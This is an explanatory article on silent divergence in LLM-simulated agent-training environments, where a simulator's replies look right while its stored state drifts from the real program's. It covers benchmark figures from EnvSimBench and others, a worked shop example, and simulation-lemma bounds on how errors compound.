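# Silent Divergence in LLM-Simulated Environments and Its Effect on Agent Training

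## What is an LLM-simulated environment, and what is silent divergence?

An LLM-simulated environment is a setting for training or testing AI agents in which a large language model (LLM) writes the replies that a working program would otherwise return. The agent, also a language model, issues commands such as database queries, bookings or file edits, and the simulating model answers each one with text that resembles the program's output, without running the command. The method is flexible and often cheap, but it can lead to silent divergence, a hard-to-notice problem in which the replies look right while the underlying situation drifts from what the real program would have produced.

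### One booking in two environments

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents using an airline database with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent cannot open the database directly, but it has 13 tools, six of which change records. When it calls one of these, book_reservation, to make a booking, a Python function checks the request, updates the database and returns a short reply. If the call names a payment method missing from the customer's profile, the function returns "Error: payment not found".

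The contents of the database at a given moment are the *state* of the environment. A tool call is an *action*, the tool's reply is an *observation*, and the step from one state to the next is a *transition*. The program that carries out the transition, here the Python function, is the *executor*. It maps a state s and an action a to a new state s′ and an observation o:

(s, a) → (s′, o)

For database tools this mapping is deterministic. The customer is less predictable because a language model simulates the customer even in τ-bench, so *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) counts the customer's identity and preferences as a second hidden part of the state. A *rollout*, or trajectory, is one complete run through a task, from the first request to the end of the conversation. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing the next action from what it has seen so far.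 In a language model, the numerical weights determine this rule, and training changes them.

In an LLM-simulated environment, a language model called the *simulator* replaces the Python function. It reads a description of the tool, the conversation so far and the agent's call, then writes a reply. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan et al., 2025) gives an example from an airline task. The agent asks for the profile of customer nina_cho_7712, but the simulator has no profile to look up. It takes what it can from the reservation details and fills the other fields "with plausible data": an email address, a street in New York, a date of birth and a credit card.

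An invented profile does little harm as long as later replies are consistent with it. A booking is harder to simulate because it changes the database. Suppose the customer pays a 300-dollar fare with a gift card worth 500 dollars. The executor would store the reservation, add it to the customer's profile and leave 200 dollars on the card. The simulator returns the same confirmation as the executor would, but in its version of the database the card still holds 500 dollars. Nobody can tell this from the conversation. If the agent later charges a 400-dollar flight to the same card, the simulator accepts a payment that the airline's system would refuse.

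### How agents learn from rollouts

Such mistakes matter because developers train agents on the rollouts. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they adjust the model's weights to make it more likely to produce the agent's part of recorded rollouts, using the environment's replies only as context. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on simulated rollouts, they trained them to predict the agent's words and masked everything else. The agent therefore learns which action to take after seeing a tool reply, but not how to write one.

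In *reinforcement learning*, the agent acts for itself and receives a numerical reward for the result. *MiRL* (2026) describes a typical setup for agents that work in a computer terminal. At each step the agent reads the instruction and its earlier steps and their outputs, then writes brief reasoning and a command. Once it submits its work or reaches the step limit, tests check the final state of the machine, and the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. τ-bench likewise compares the final database with the one correct outcome, and also checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. A simulator may leave no machine or database to inspect. Li and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini play the environment and then judge from the transcript whether the agent had succeeded.

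In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning method for agents, the agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt, or rollout, receives a reward. A rollout's score is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the actions in above-average rollouts more likely and those in below-average rollouts less likely.

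### Why developers replace the executor

Reinforcement learning needs a very large number of tool calls, and real services are poorly suited to handling them. *ParaAgent* (2026) cites costs, instability and privacy risks as reasons to keep training away from live APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another. Its library covers 50,011 tool interfaces in 52 categories, far more than a research team could plausibly host as working copies. *GTM* (2025), which trains a single model to imitate tools in general, says this replaces per-call fees with the predictable cost of running the simulator. *CM2* (2026) describes the engineering work of maintaining real APIs as the fundamental obstacle to reinforcement learning for tool use, and calls simulation by language models "the dominant paradigm" for avoiding it.

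An LLM can simulate a tool that does not exist. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, supplied little more than the names and parameters of tools. One free 8-billion-parameter model generated the tasks, simulated the user, answered the tool calls and graded the rollouts. Training an agent of the same size took 30 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, compared with 170 hours using EnvScaler, a system whose tools run as real code. The paper attributes EnvScaler's longer training to its complex environments, so the comparison does not isolate the time saved by simulation.

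The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, reject cost as the motive for their simulator, which imitates seven kinds of environment. They cite work where real execution is infeasible because an operation cannot be undone, the system is proprietary or no public implementation exists. They also want control over the environment, so that a developer can instruct the simulator to simulate running out of disk space halfway through a software installation, or to return only part of a search result so that the agent has to ask again. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, consider systems that developers can no longer access, and rebuild their behaviour from logs of past interactions.

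Alternatively, a language model can write the environment's program once, and an ordinary interpreter then runs it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes this approach from the one in which the model's own output is the transition. Code written by a model may misrepresent the airline's rules, but it is still an executor, so if it deducts 300 dollars from a gift card, the deduction stays in the database. The kind of silent divergence in the booking example arises when no such program records the state.

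### What the simulator knows about the state

Simulators differ in what they receive at each step. Many work from the transcript alone. The Qwen Team's simulator predicts the next observation from a general description of the environment, the earlier actions and observations, and the current action. The description can include a starting configuration, but the simulator receives no updated copy of the state later. In *EnvSimBench*, a benchmark for simulators, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) point out that such a model must work out the current state from the history, decide what the action changes, and word the reply, all at the same time.

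The transcript can be a poor guide to the environment's state. Long and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a file called report.txt. The deletion may print nothing, yet a later attempt to read the file should fail. A careful simulator can deduce this because the transcript contains the delete command. But if nobody has looked up the balance of the gift card, the transcript doesn't contain it, so a transcript-only simulator has to make up a figure when first asked, then keep track of that figure and any changes to it.

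A simulator can instead receive the full state at every step. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the model gets the stored records, the tool call and the tool's source code. It returns a reply and a list of additions, modifications and deletions, which a program applies to the old records. The model no longer has to reconstruct the state, so any mistake must come from the current step.

In the benchmark, an executor recorded the state, so every prediction starts from a correct state. In training without an executor, however, the only state available is the one the simulator produced at the previous step. Trace2Env, a system by Long and colleagues, keeps an explicit record of this state. A model proposes a reply and a set of changes, and a checking program commits the changes that pass its rules. The record protects against forgetting, but it does not guarantee that the entries are right. An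 error that passes the check persists just as a correct entry does.

### Silent errors and silent divergence

A *silent error* is a single simulated step with the right observation and the wrong new state. Let the executor and the simulator start from the same state s and process the same action a. The executor produces s′ and o, and the simulator produces ŝ′ and ô. The step is a silent error if

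ô = o but ŝ′ ≠ s′.

The gift card that keeps its 500 dollars fits this definition. *Silent divergence* is the gap that builds up over a whole rollout. At any step, the divergence is the difference between the simulator's state and the state the executor would have reached if it had run the actions the agent chose in simulation, in the same order and from the same starting state. It is silent as long as nothing in the rollout reveals it.

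The term "silent divergence" comes from Liu and colleagues, who write that "such silent divergences accumulate and systematically bias agent behavior" in training. Their benchmark scores individual steps, each from a correct starting state, so it can show that silent errors occur. That these errors accumulate and bias agents is an inference from those results.

Silent divergence can also begin with a reply that is false but plausible. Long and colleagues describe a rollout in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, in which the agent tried to put down a tissue box with a command that the game does not support. The command would have done nothing in the real game, but a simulator working from a prompt alone replied that it had succeeded, and its later replies were consistent with that. Comparing the reply with the real game's would have exposed the mistake at once, so it was not a silent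 error. But the agent had no real game to compare against, so it could not distinguish this mistake from a silent error.

A *visible error* is generally one that can be found by comparing the simulator's reply with the executor's. In one case from Liu and colleagues, the records showed a task as "in progress", but the simulator refused to mark it as complete, giving the reason that it was already complete. An agent that had just read the task's status might notice the contradiction on its own.

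A mismatch in the reply can also be harmless. In one case, the executor returned a structured record with a failure flag and the message "Security not found", while a model returned only the message. The message still identified the error and the predicted state was correct, but an exact string comparison counts the reply as a failure. Mismatches in stored values can be harmless too. If the executor writes the current time into a record, a simulator can hardly match it to the second, and few tasks depend on its doing so. Right and wrong are easiest to tell apart for databases and files with fixed rules. The survey by Li, Wang and colleagues notes that textual environments in general rarely have a single correct continuation, and this applies to search results and a customer's next remark.

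An agent can also be wrong about an environment that works correctly. *State Drift in Language-Conditioned Autonomous Agents* (2026) compares an agent's written notes with the true facts in two small text tasks, and finds that the notes go wrong and stay wrong while the reasoning still looks coherent. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one model with 2 billion parameters and uses the length of the reasoning as a proxy for its coherence, but the phenomenon is familiar. *StateMirror* (2026) addresses a similar problem in programming, where an agent's tool calls contradict the actual contents of its workspace. In these cases the agent can recover by checking again, because the environment will return the true state. Under silent divergence, checking again may only confirm the mistake. The agent that checks the gift card before booking another flight reads a balance of 500 dollars and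 can reasonably act on it.

### What "true" means without an executor

All of these definitions compare the simulator with an executor. This works for the airline database even if training never uses the real tools, because anyone can run the agent's calls through the Python functions afterwards and inspect the result. If a system survives only in logs, there is still a fact about what it would have done, but we can check it against the logs only for actions that someone took. If the tools never existed, there is no such fact, so an invented customer profile from an invented airline cannot be false.

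Tang and colleagues argue that this need not matter, because reasonable and consistent feedback is enough. In their example of a weather service, the exact weather reported for Seattle matters less than whether the agent picks the right tool, passes the right city and date, reads the fields and answers accordingly. The argument is persuasive for a weather query, which changes nothing in the environment, but less so for a booking system, where much of what the agent should learn is how one action affects what it can do next.

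Without an executor, a developer can still check whether the simulator contradicts itself or its instructions. Tang and colleagues used a stronger language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to score 100 simulated rollouts from 1 to 5. The average was 4.37 for internal consistency and 3.88 for overall fidelity. Because the judge had no reference to compare against, the fidelity score reflects only how believable it rated the replies. When they repeated the test with EnvScaler tools, which store state, consistency rose to 4.72 and fidelity to 4.36. These scores also came from the judge, although EnvScaler's tools include executable code that could have served as a reference.

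A simulator can be consistent and still be wrong. A check for contradictions would catch a simulator that reports 200 dollars on the gift card in one reply and 500 in the next, with no refund in between. But it would miss the error in the tissue-box rollout, because every reply after the first mistake agreed with the ones before. Liu and colleagues, whose own results all rely on executors, therefore caution that environments with implicit rules or no execution reference require separate validation.

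## How often is the state wrong when the reply looks right?

Counting silent errors requires knowing both the correct reply and the correct new state for the same step. Liu and colleagues obtained both by running real tool code. Their benchmark, EnvSimBench, published in May 2026, contains 400 single steps from 167 environments and offers the most direct evidence on the question. Four of the six models with the necessary figures made silent errors on 24% to 88% of the steps that should have changed one to five stored fields, depending on the model and the number of fields.

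### How EnvSimBench scores a step

Liu and colleagues started from 191 environments made by EnvScaler, whose tools run as real code. An agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, took up to 30 steps in each environment while the executor logged each call, its reply, and the state before and after. The researchers selected 20 calls from these logs that fail, 80 that succeed without changing anything, such as lookups, and 300 that make one to twelve changes to the stored records. A new record counts as one change, so the airline booking would count as about three: the reservation, the entry in the customer's profile and the balance on the gift card.

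Given the true old state s, the call and the tool's code, the simulator returns a reply ô and a list of changes Δ̂, and a program applies the list to s. Two scores compare the result with the executor's reply o and new state s′:

FM = 1 if ô = o, otherwise 0

CM = 1 if Apply(s, Δ̂) = s′, otherwise 0

*Feedback Match* (FM) is 1 for a step if the reply equals the executor's exactly, and 0 otherwise. *Config Match* (CM) scores the new state the same way, so one wrong field out of twelve makes CM zero. A silent error is a step with FM = 1 and CM = 0. The average of each score over many steps is the share of steps that match exactly.

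These conditions are easier for the simulator than those in most training setups, because every step starts from a correct state and the simulator is given the rules.

### Right about nothing, wrong about changes

The researchers first tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5 without letting them reason before answering. On the 100 steps where the state should stay as it is, CM was 99–100% for every model, but a program that always returned an empty list of changes would score 100%.

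On the 300 steps that should change the state, CM ranged from 10% for DeepSeek to 23% for Qwen. The models' replies were often much more accurate than their states. GLM-5 matched 82% of the replies but only 21% of the new states.

Liu and colleagues call the drop the "state-change cliff". They later built an expanded set with 100 steps for each number of changes, which gives steadier estimates. The table shows the lowest and highest CM among the seven models.

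| Changes to the state | Steps in original set | CM, original set | CM, expanded set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 25 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 25 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 50 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 50 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 50 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 50 | 0–8% | 3–9% |
| 7–12 (pooled) | 50 | 4–28% | 1–9% |

In the original set, the models did better at three changes than at two. This was probably sampling noise, since every model does worse at three than at two in the expanded set. The recovery at seven changes persists in the expanded set, where CM is 6–24% at seven, compared with 3–9% at six and 0–7% at eight.

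The recovery occurs because many of the large updates that models get right repeat one pattern. A call named block_dates, for instance, marks every day in a range as unavailable, so ten days produce ten changes that differ only in the date. All six models in the paper's analysis of that example got it right. Other calls overwrite the fields of a single reservation with values given in the call. Five unrelated changes are harder than ten that follow one pattern, so the number of changes is only a rough measure of difficulty.

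Letting the models reason first made little difference to the states. CM on state-changing steps rose to 19–25%, mostly because DeepSeek improved from 10% to 19%. The other six models changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Reasoning had a much larger effect on some of the replies, which affects how many of the errors are silent.

### The silent-error rate

Liu and colleagues report the share of wrong states that came with a matching reply for six of the models. This share was 85–90% for GLM-5 at one to five changes and 0–29% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at one to six changes.

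These percentages describe only the steps that went wrong. To get the share of all steps that are silent errors, we have to multiply by the failure rate:

silent-error rate = (1 − CM) × share of wrong states with a matching reply

At one change, GLM-5 got the state wrong in 36% of steps, and 89% of those had a matching reply, so the rate is 0.36 × 0.89, or about 32%. The group is small enough to recover the counts behind these percentages. Of 25 steps, nine had a wrong state, and eight of the nine had the right reply. The same calculation for the other models and change counts gives the following shares of all steps:

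| Changes | GLM-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | MiniMax-M2.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 52% | 24% | 32% | 4% | 8% |
| 2 | 68% | 72% | 56% | 64% | 20% | 8% |
| 3 | 62% | 62% | 46% | 54% | 14% | 0% |
| 4 | 66% | 82% | 48% | 50% | 26% | 0% |
| 5 | 88% | 72% | 72% | 76% | 26% | 22% |
| 6 | 56% | 58% | 66% | 22% | 8% | 28% |

A low rate in this table can reflect worse replies rather than correct states. At six changes, Gemini's rate falls to 22% because its replies got worse, while 94% of its states were still wrong.

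The paper's text gives a lower estimate for the first four models, stating that 50–64% of wrong states at three or more changes had a matching reply. Its tables do not support this, since they imply a share of at least 75% for GLM-5.

Claude and MiniMax appear much safer than the others, and Liu and colleagues suggest that they may be safer in a pipeline that treats mismatched replies as a warning. The suggestion is weak because most of the mismatches seem to come from formatting. Both models tended to return the message without the structured record around it, and Claude did this even when its state was right. On the 20 failing calls, Claude matched 15% of replies and 100% of states, so treating mismatches as warnings would have raised 17 false alarms. Training without an executor also provides no correct reply to compare against.

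The advantage also disappears when Claude reasons. Its FM on state-changing steps rises from 12% to 61%, while its CM only goes from 17% to 20%. The paper does not report how often the two coincide in this mode, but the totals set a minimum. Steps with a right reply have either a right state or a wrong one, and those with a right state cannot exceed CM. Therefore

silent-error rate ≥ FM − CM,

which for Claude with reasoning is at least 41% of state-changing steps. Better formatting had turned many of its visible errors into silent ones.

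These rates don't measure how common silent errors are in an ordinary rollout. The benchmark is designed so that three quarters of its steps change the state, whereas an agent may spend most of its time looking things up. If one step in five changed a single field and the rest changed nothing, GLM-5's 32% would come to about 6% of all steps. The share would be higher for a booking agent that often makes three changes at once.

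### What goes wrong

The call verify_otp, which checks a one-time password, is an example of a correct reply with a wrong state. A successful check should update five fields in three parts of the records, including the time of verification and a flag that marks the user as verified. Six of the seven models returned the right reply, but all seven got the state wrong. DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM-5 updated the same three fields and left out the flag and the time. Claude and MiniMax set the flag, but each missed the time and one other field. GPT-5.4 predicted no changes, and its reply was also wrong.

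Qwen came closest. It identified all five fields, but the time it entered was about 34 seconds later than the executor's clock. CM counts this the same as a missing verification flag, although the consequences could be very different. A later tool that checks the flag might reject the user, while a 34-second difference would affect few tools.

Missing side effects are common in the benchmark. When a model got the state wrong on a call that should have created a new record as part of a larger update, the record was missing in 68–79% of cases. For example, return_equipment should update four fields and add a log entry. DeepSeek gave the right reply but left out one of the fields and the log entry. GPT-5.4 was the only model to get all four fields right, but it created the log entry under an invented key. Four others gave the equipment a status that sounds reasonable for returned goods but appears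 nowhere in the tool's code. They seem to have relied on what such systems usually do, even though they were given the actual rules.

The same habit may explain why models reject valid calls. In one step, the agent used add_observations to submit three wildlife sightings made about 11.6 days apart, and the executor accepted them. DeepSeek rejected all three as duplicates "within 1 minute". Gemini, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them for having invalid latitudes, including 38.75 degrees, which is valid. The code contained no such rules. Claude and MiniMax accepted the sightings and reported success but stored wrong details. Claude's records contained invented observer IDs and timestamps.

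Claude's reply in that case had the right content, but the benchmark must have scored it as a mismatch, because none of Claude's 50 replies at three changes matched exactly. An agent would have read that the sightings were saved and had no reason to doubt it, so exact matching misses some errors that are silent in practice.

*MCP-Persona* (2026), which compares simulated personal applications with the real ones, reports a similar tendency to refuse. Each simulator received the state that preceded the real call, so it could not fail merely because a user or file was missing. The baseline simulator still scored only 53.3% on F1, which combines false alarms and misses, and it often rejected valid but complex requests because of "hallucinated constraints".

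Invented rejections are visible errors, and so is the earlier example, in which DeepSeek answered a complete_task call by describing an unfinished task as complete. On the same step, Gemini replied that the task depended on something unfinished, and MiniMax replied that the task did not exist. The three replies contradicted the same records in different ways, so a simple gap in the prompt is an unlikely cause. Supplying the true state means the model doesn't have to remember it, but the model can still fail to use it.

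### How many of the failures are harmless?

Some values that CM requires, such as clock times and record keys built from them, cannot be predicted from the code. Depending on the model, 23–28% of the failures at three or more changes involved such a field.

If the unpredictable value were the only mistake in every one of those failures, excusing it would raise CM at three or more changes from 8–19% to 30–42% for the six models with figures, so well over half of the states would still be wrong. The true correction is smaller, because many of these steps contain other mistakes too, as verify_otp does for most models. Unpredictable values especially affect the silent-error rates, since a wrong timestamp in a record seldom appears in the reply.

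*Qwen-AgentWorld* includes a more lenient benchmark, which divides the contents of a reply into three types. Anything that follows from the commands, such as the output of a calculation, must match exactly. Details the environment already had, such as the installed version of a compiler, only have to be plausible. Times, process numbers and memory addresses only need the right format and a sensible range. A language model that sees the real reply then scores the simulated one on five qualities. Qwen's 34 seconds would be acceptable under these rules. But the benchmark scores only replies, so it would miss a wrong state behind a correct reply. EnvSimBench could apply the same three types to its stored fields, so that its failures better reflected actual harm.

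Small samples limit the finer comparisons. The original set has 25 steps each at one and two changes, so a single step moves a score by four points. Some groups above eight changes have only four to six steps, so one step moves a score by 17–25 points. The main decline is much larger than this uncertainty. In the expanded set, Gemini's CM is 81% at one change (95% interval 72–88%) and 5% at five changes (about 2–10%). Differences between models within a table row are far less certain.

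The results also come only from databases and services with explicit rules, all made by one automated system. They provide little evidence about simulated web searches or conversations.

### GPT-4 in text games

Wang, Todd and colleagues had seen part of this pattern two years earlier, in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024). They tested GPT-4 on steps from 31 text games about science and everyday life. Each game's program recorded the true state before and after every action. GPT-4 received the earlier state and the action, usually with a description of the rules, and had to produce the next state. On steps where the state should have changed, GPT-4 was right at most 59.9% of the time.

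Wang and colleagues separated the direct effect of an action from the changes the environment then makes by itself. When an agent turns on a tap, the direct effect is that the tap is on, and the cup in the sink then fills with water. GPT-4 predicted up to 77.1% of direct changes correctly, but at most 49.7% of the changes that followed. When it had to predict both at once, it tended to update only what the action changed directly, much like the models that omitted the log entry in return_equipment. It handled simple on-off properties well and made most of its mistakes on properties that needed arithmetic or background knowledge, such as temperature or the aperture of a camera.

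Four of the researchers tried the task on five games where GPT-4 did poorly. They averaged 80% accuracy, against 49% for GPT-4 on the same steps. The comparison is small and the choice of games favours the humans, but it suggests the rules were clear enough for a careful reader.

EnvSimBench uses different records, rules and updates from Wang and colleagues' test, so the percentages are not comparable, and its lower scores do not mean that simulators got worse after 2024. EnvSimBench also scores the reply. Wang and colleagues scored only states, rewards and whether the game was over, so their results do not show how many of GPT-4's errors a player would have noticed.

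### Newer models

Several tests from September and October 2026 cover models released after GPT-5.4. They provide evidence on whether newer models still lose track of the state, but none scores the reply and the stored state of the same step separately, so their results cannot be added to the table of silent-error rates.

For *CTE-Bench*, Zhang (2026) altered the code or stored data of six small services, including a bank ledger and a shopping cart, and asked models to predict the replies to later calls. Four models, shown the correct recent replies, predicted the exact reply in 54–62% of the cases that the alteration affected. They predicted whether the call would succeed or fail with higher accuracy, 76–87%. This gap helps explain why silent errors are so common in EnvSimBench. If a tool's reply only confirms success, a simulator can get it right without computing any balance or counter,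 and the reply does not reveal which values the simulator got wrong.

In Zhang's test, reasoning raised the exact-match score of DeepSeek V4-Flash, the only model in the controlled comparison, from 62% to 81%. It is unclear why reasoning did so little for the states in EnvSimBench. One possible reason is that Zhang's services are fully deterministic, so a model can derive every value through careful reasoning, whereas EnvSimBench also requires times from a real clock. Another is that a reply usually contains only a few values, while CM requires the whole state to be right.

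*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested state prediction directly. Eight models, among them GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, had to predict which fields of a simulated world would change and to what values. Their F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.24–0.72 when they had explicit rules and 0.03–0.15 when they had only a loose description of the rules. With the loose description, they still scored 0.28–0.50 at predicting which rules would take effect. A model might, for example, predict that a payment will reduce a balance but get the new balance wrong. The test has only six worlds, and the models had to predict several stretches in a row without correction, so earlier errors contribute to the low scores.

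*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the newer tests, with 1,632 items from code, business tools, games, science and dialogue. A model is given the history of an interaction and one last action, and predicts the environment's response. The researchers obtained the correct response by executing the action. Unlike in EnvSimBench, the model does not receive a record of the current state. GPT-6 Astra was the best of 20 models, with 49.6% of responses correct. Grok 4.6 followed with 28.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 26.4% even though its provider's safeguards blocked 41% of the items. Qwen-AgentWorld's smaller model, which the Qwen Team trained as a simulator, scored 14.5%.

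The results again depend on how much the action changes. On average, models succeeded on 43.5% of items where the state stays the same, about 27% where the action changes only things it names, and 5.1% where it also changes things it does not name, as when a booking affects the customer's profile. GPT-6 Astra scored 34.3% on that last group. The group does not isolate side effects, because nearly all of its items are long artificial audits in which the model has to combine information from hundreds of turns, and one wrong value fails the whole answer.

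When the real action succeeded, the models in GlobeBench predicted an error in only 1.2% of cases, an encouraging difference from EnvSimBench. Invented rejections may have become rare, although the two benchmarks use different tasks and GlobeBench does not show the models the tool's code. Saban and colleagues found that many failures were instead well-formed answers that reported the wrong state. In one game, the player tried to craft an item after using up the crafting quota, a limit from eleven turns earlier. The game rejected the action, but Qwen 3.8 Max reported that the item had been made.

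In one audit, requests need enough weighted votes to be allowed, and the weights depend on a number that the environment never prints. Over 720 turns, the history sets or changes this number 49 times. GPT-6 Astra arrived at the true value, 89, and correctly allowed the first request. Grok 4.6 arrived at 262 and denied it. Grok's weights, its status for the resource and its reason for the denial all followed correctly from 262, so an agent reading the answer would have found no mistake in the reasoning.

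## How does one wrong update spread through a rollout?

A wrong update can stay hidden for the rest of a rollout, appear in a later reply, lead to further wrong records, or disappear when a later call overwrites it. One mistake can do several of these in turn. Reinforcement learning theory gives an upper limit on the average damage, but at the error rates in EnvSimBench that limit soon becomes too loose to be useful. The actual damage depends on which mistakes later steps encounter.

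### One mistake in six calls

In an invented example, an agent handles orders for an online shop that has four desk lamps in stock. The shop's program accepts an order if there are enough lamps, deducts the ordered lamps from the stock and confirms the order without mentioning the new count. Cancelling an order deletes it and puts its lamps back in stock. A simulator that stores the state replaces this program. Its only mistake is failing to deduct the lamps in the first order.

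The table compares the simulation with what the executor would have done if it had received the same six calls.

| Call | Executor's reply | Simulator's reply | True state afterwards | Simulated state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Order 3 lamps | Order A1 confirmed | Order A1 confirmed | 1 lamp; order A1 | 4 lamps; order A1 |
| 2. Change the address on A1 | Address saved | Address saved | 1 lamp; order A1 | 4 lamps; order A1 |
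| 3. Look up the stock | 1 lamp | 4 lamps | 1 lamp; order A1 | 4 lamps; order A1 |
| 4. Order 2 lamps | Not enough stock | Order A2 confirmed | 1 lamp; order A1 | 2 lamps; orders A1, A2 |
| 5. Set the stock to 10 after a delivery | Stock set to 10 | Stock set to 10 | 10 lamps; order A1 | 10 lamps; orders A1, A2 |
| 6. Cancel A2 | Order not found | Order A2 cancelled | 10 lamps; order A1 | 12 lamps; order A1 |

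The first call is a silent error because the simulator and the executor give the same reply but end up with different stock counts. The error is *dormant* during the second call because changing an address doesn't involve the stock. It *surfaces* in the third call, when the simulator reports four lamps. Comparing that reply with the executor's would reveal the mismatch, but the agent sees only the simulator's reply, and four is a believable number.

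The agent then sells two more lamps. The real shop would refuse, but the simulator accepts the order and creates a second false record, order A2. The delivery overwrites the wrong stock count, which corrects the original error but leaves A2 in place. When the customer cancels A2, the simulator adds two lamps that never left the shelf back to the stock count, making it wrong again.

The simulator handled one update incorrectly, but its state was wrong after each of the six calls, and three of its six replies differed from the executor's. If a benchmark restored the true state before each call, the same simulator would get all six replies and five of the six new states right. EnvSimBench (Liu et al.) restores the state this way, so it does not measure how errors accumulate.

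The table holds the calls fixed, although the agent chose them based on the simulator's replies. In the real shop, the agent would have read that one lamp was left and might never have tried to sell two. Replaying the simulated calls in the real shop can therefore give a different result from running the agent there, because an agent that sees the true stock can adapt.

### Stored states and transcripts

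A simulator that stores the state repeats its mistake automatically. If the record wrongly lists four lamps, every lookup returns four until another call changes the number.

A simulator that works from the transcript has no stored count. When the agent looks up the stock in the third call, the simulator has to reconstruct it, and the confirmation of A1 never mentioned a change. It needs to find the starting count in the conversation, infer that orders reduce the stock, and subtract three. If it does, it answers correctly and the first call has done no harm. It could also repeat the old count of four. Liu and colleagues describe what such a simulator can know as a *belief state*, a probability for each possible current state s given the history h of calls and replies:

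b(s) = Pr(S = s | h)

The transcript-based simulator therefore does not automatically carry an omission forward. It can get the count right or wrong at each lookup, even if it would have answered correctly a few steps earlier. A lapse of this kind let the player in GlobeBench craft an item after using up the quota.

The two simulators differ less once an error appears in a reply. After the reply "4 lamps", the false count is part of the transcript, and a simulator that keeps its replies consistent will build on it much as it would on a stored value. An explicit correction, such as setting the stock to 10, helps both simulators.

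Language models have a related weakness when they play the agent. *TurnFlow* (2026) tested nine models on 490 conversations in which a simulated user revealed requirements gradually. It found that models can give helpful answers at each turn and still fail to reconcile all the requirements in their final decision. Tracking a user's requirements is only analogous to tracking the state of a database, but both require a model to keep track of information scattered over many turns.

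### An upper limit on the damage

Suppose the simulator produces a wrong reply or a wrong new state with probability at most ε at every step, whatever has happened so far. How far apart can the simulated and real environments be after t steps?

Imagine running the same agent in both at once, from the same starting state and with the same random choices. As long as the simulator has made no mistake, the two runs have the same state and the same transcript, so the agent makes the same call in both. They can differ only if at least one of the t steps was wrong. The chance of that is at most the sum of the chances for the individual steps:

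Pr(the runs differ after t steps) ≤ ε + ε + … + ε = tε

The same number limits the difference between the two state distributions. If p is the distribution of true states after t steps and q the distribution of simulated states, then for any set of states A,

|p(A) − q(A)| ≤ tε.

The largest such difference over all sets A is the *total variation distance*. For example, A could be the set of all states in which the customer has the right order. If ε is 0.02, the probability of being in A after ten steps differs by at most 0.20 between the two environments.

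Suppose the agent receives one reward between 0 and 1 at the end of H steps, and both environments apply the same correct test to the final state. The rewards are equal when the runs agree and differ by at most 1 when they don't, so the expected reward in simulation is off by at most Hε. With ε = 0.02 and H = 20, this is 0.40, so an agent that succeeds in 70% of simulated rollouts could succeed in as few as 30% of real ones, or in all of them. If a language model judges success from the transcript, its mistakes are a further source of error.

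When the agent instead receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, an early mistake can spoil all the rewards that follow it. Adding up the limits for the individual steps gives

ε(1 + 2 + … + H) = εH(H + 1)/2 ≈ εH²/2.

In the example, this is about 4 out of a possible 20. Doubling the rollout length doubles the limit for a single final reward but roughly quadruples it for a sum of rewards.

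The figure of 0.40 is slightly pessimistic because it counts rollouts with two mistakes twice. If each step independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 steps is

1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

### Where the bound comes from

This argument is a simple version of the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). Their algorithm explores an unknown environment, estimates its rules from experience and plans with the estimates, so they needed to know how accurate the estimates had to be. The lemma covers an environment with N states, in which an agent can collect a total reward of at most G over T steps. Knowing each transition probability and reward to within an amount on the order of (δ/(NTG))² is enough to predict the return of any policy to within δ.

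The proof sets aside runs that include a very unlikely transition, since these contribute little to the expected return. In the remaining runs, a small absolute error in each transition probability is also a small percentage error, and these percentage errors compound over the T steps.

This version is useless for a database, which has too many possible states. A shop with 1,000 products and between 0 and 99 of each has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible stock lists. Later versions remove N by limiting the total error in the distribution over next states, as ε does above. They also often discount later rewards by a factor γ per step, and 1/(1 − γ) then replaces the rollout length. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the limit grows with the square of this effective length, and that errors in predicting rewards are less serious than errors in predicting states.

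Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the usual version is needlessly loose. It implicitly lets a fresh share ε of the probability go wrong at every step, including in runs that have already gone wrong, until more than 100% is wrong. They tracked the share on which the two environments still agree. At least a fraction 1 − ε of it survives each step, so after t steps the distributions differ by at most

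1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ.

This is the 0.33 from the example, and it holds without assuming independence as long as no state's error exceeds ε. The improvement over the older formula is largest for long horizons. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, the older formula allows an error of 198 in a total reward that can't exceed 100, while the newer one gives about 66.

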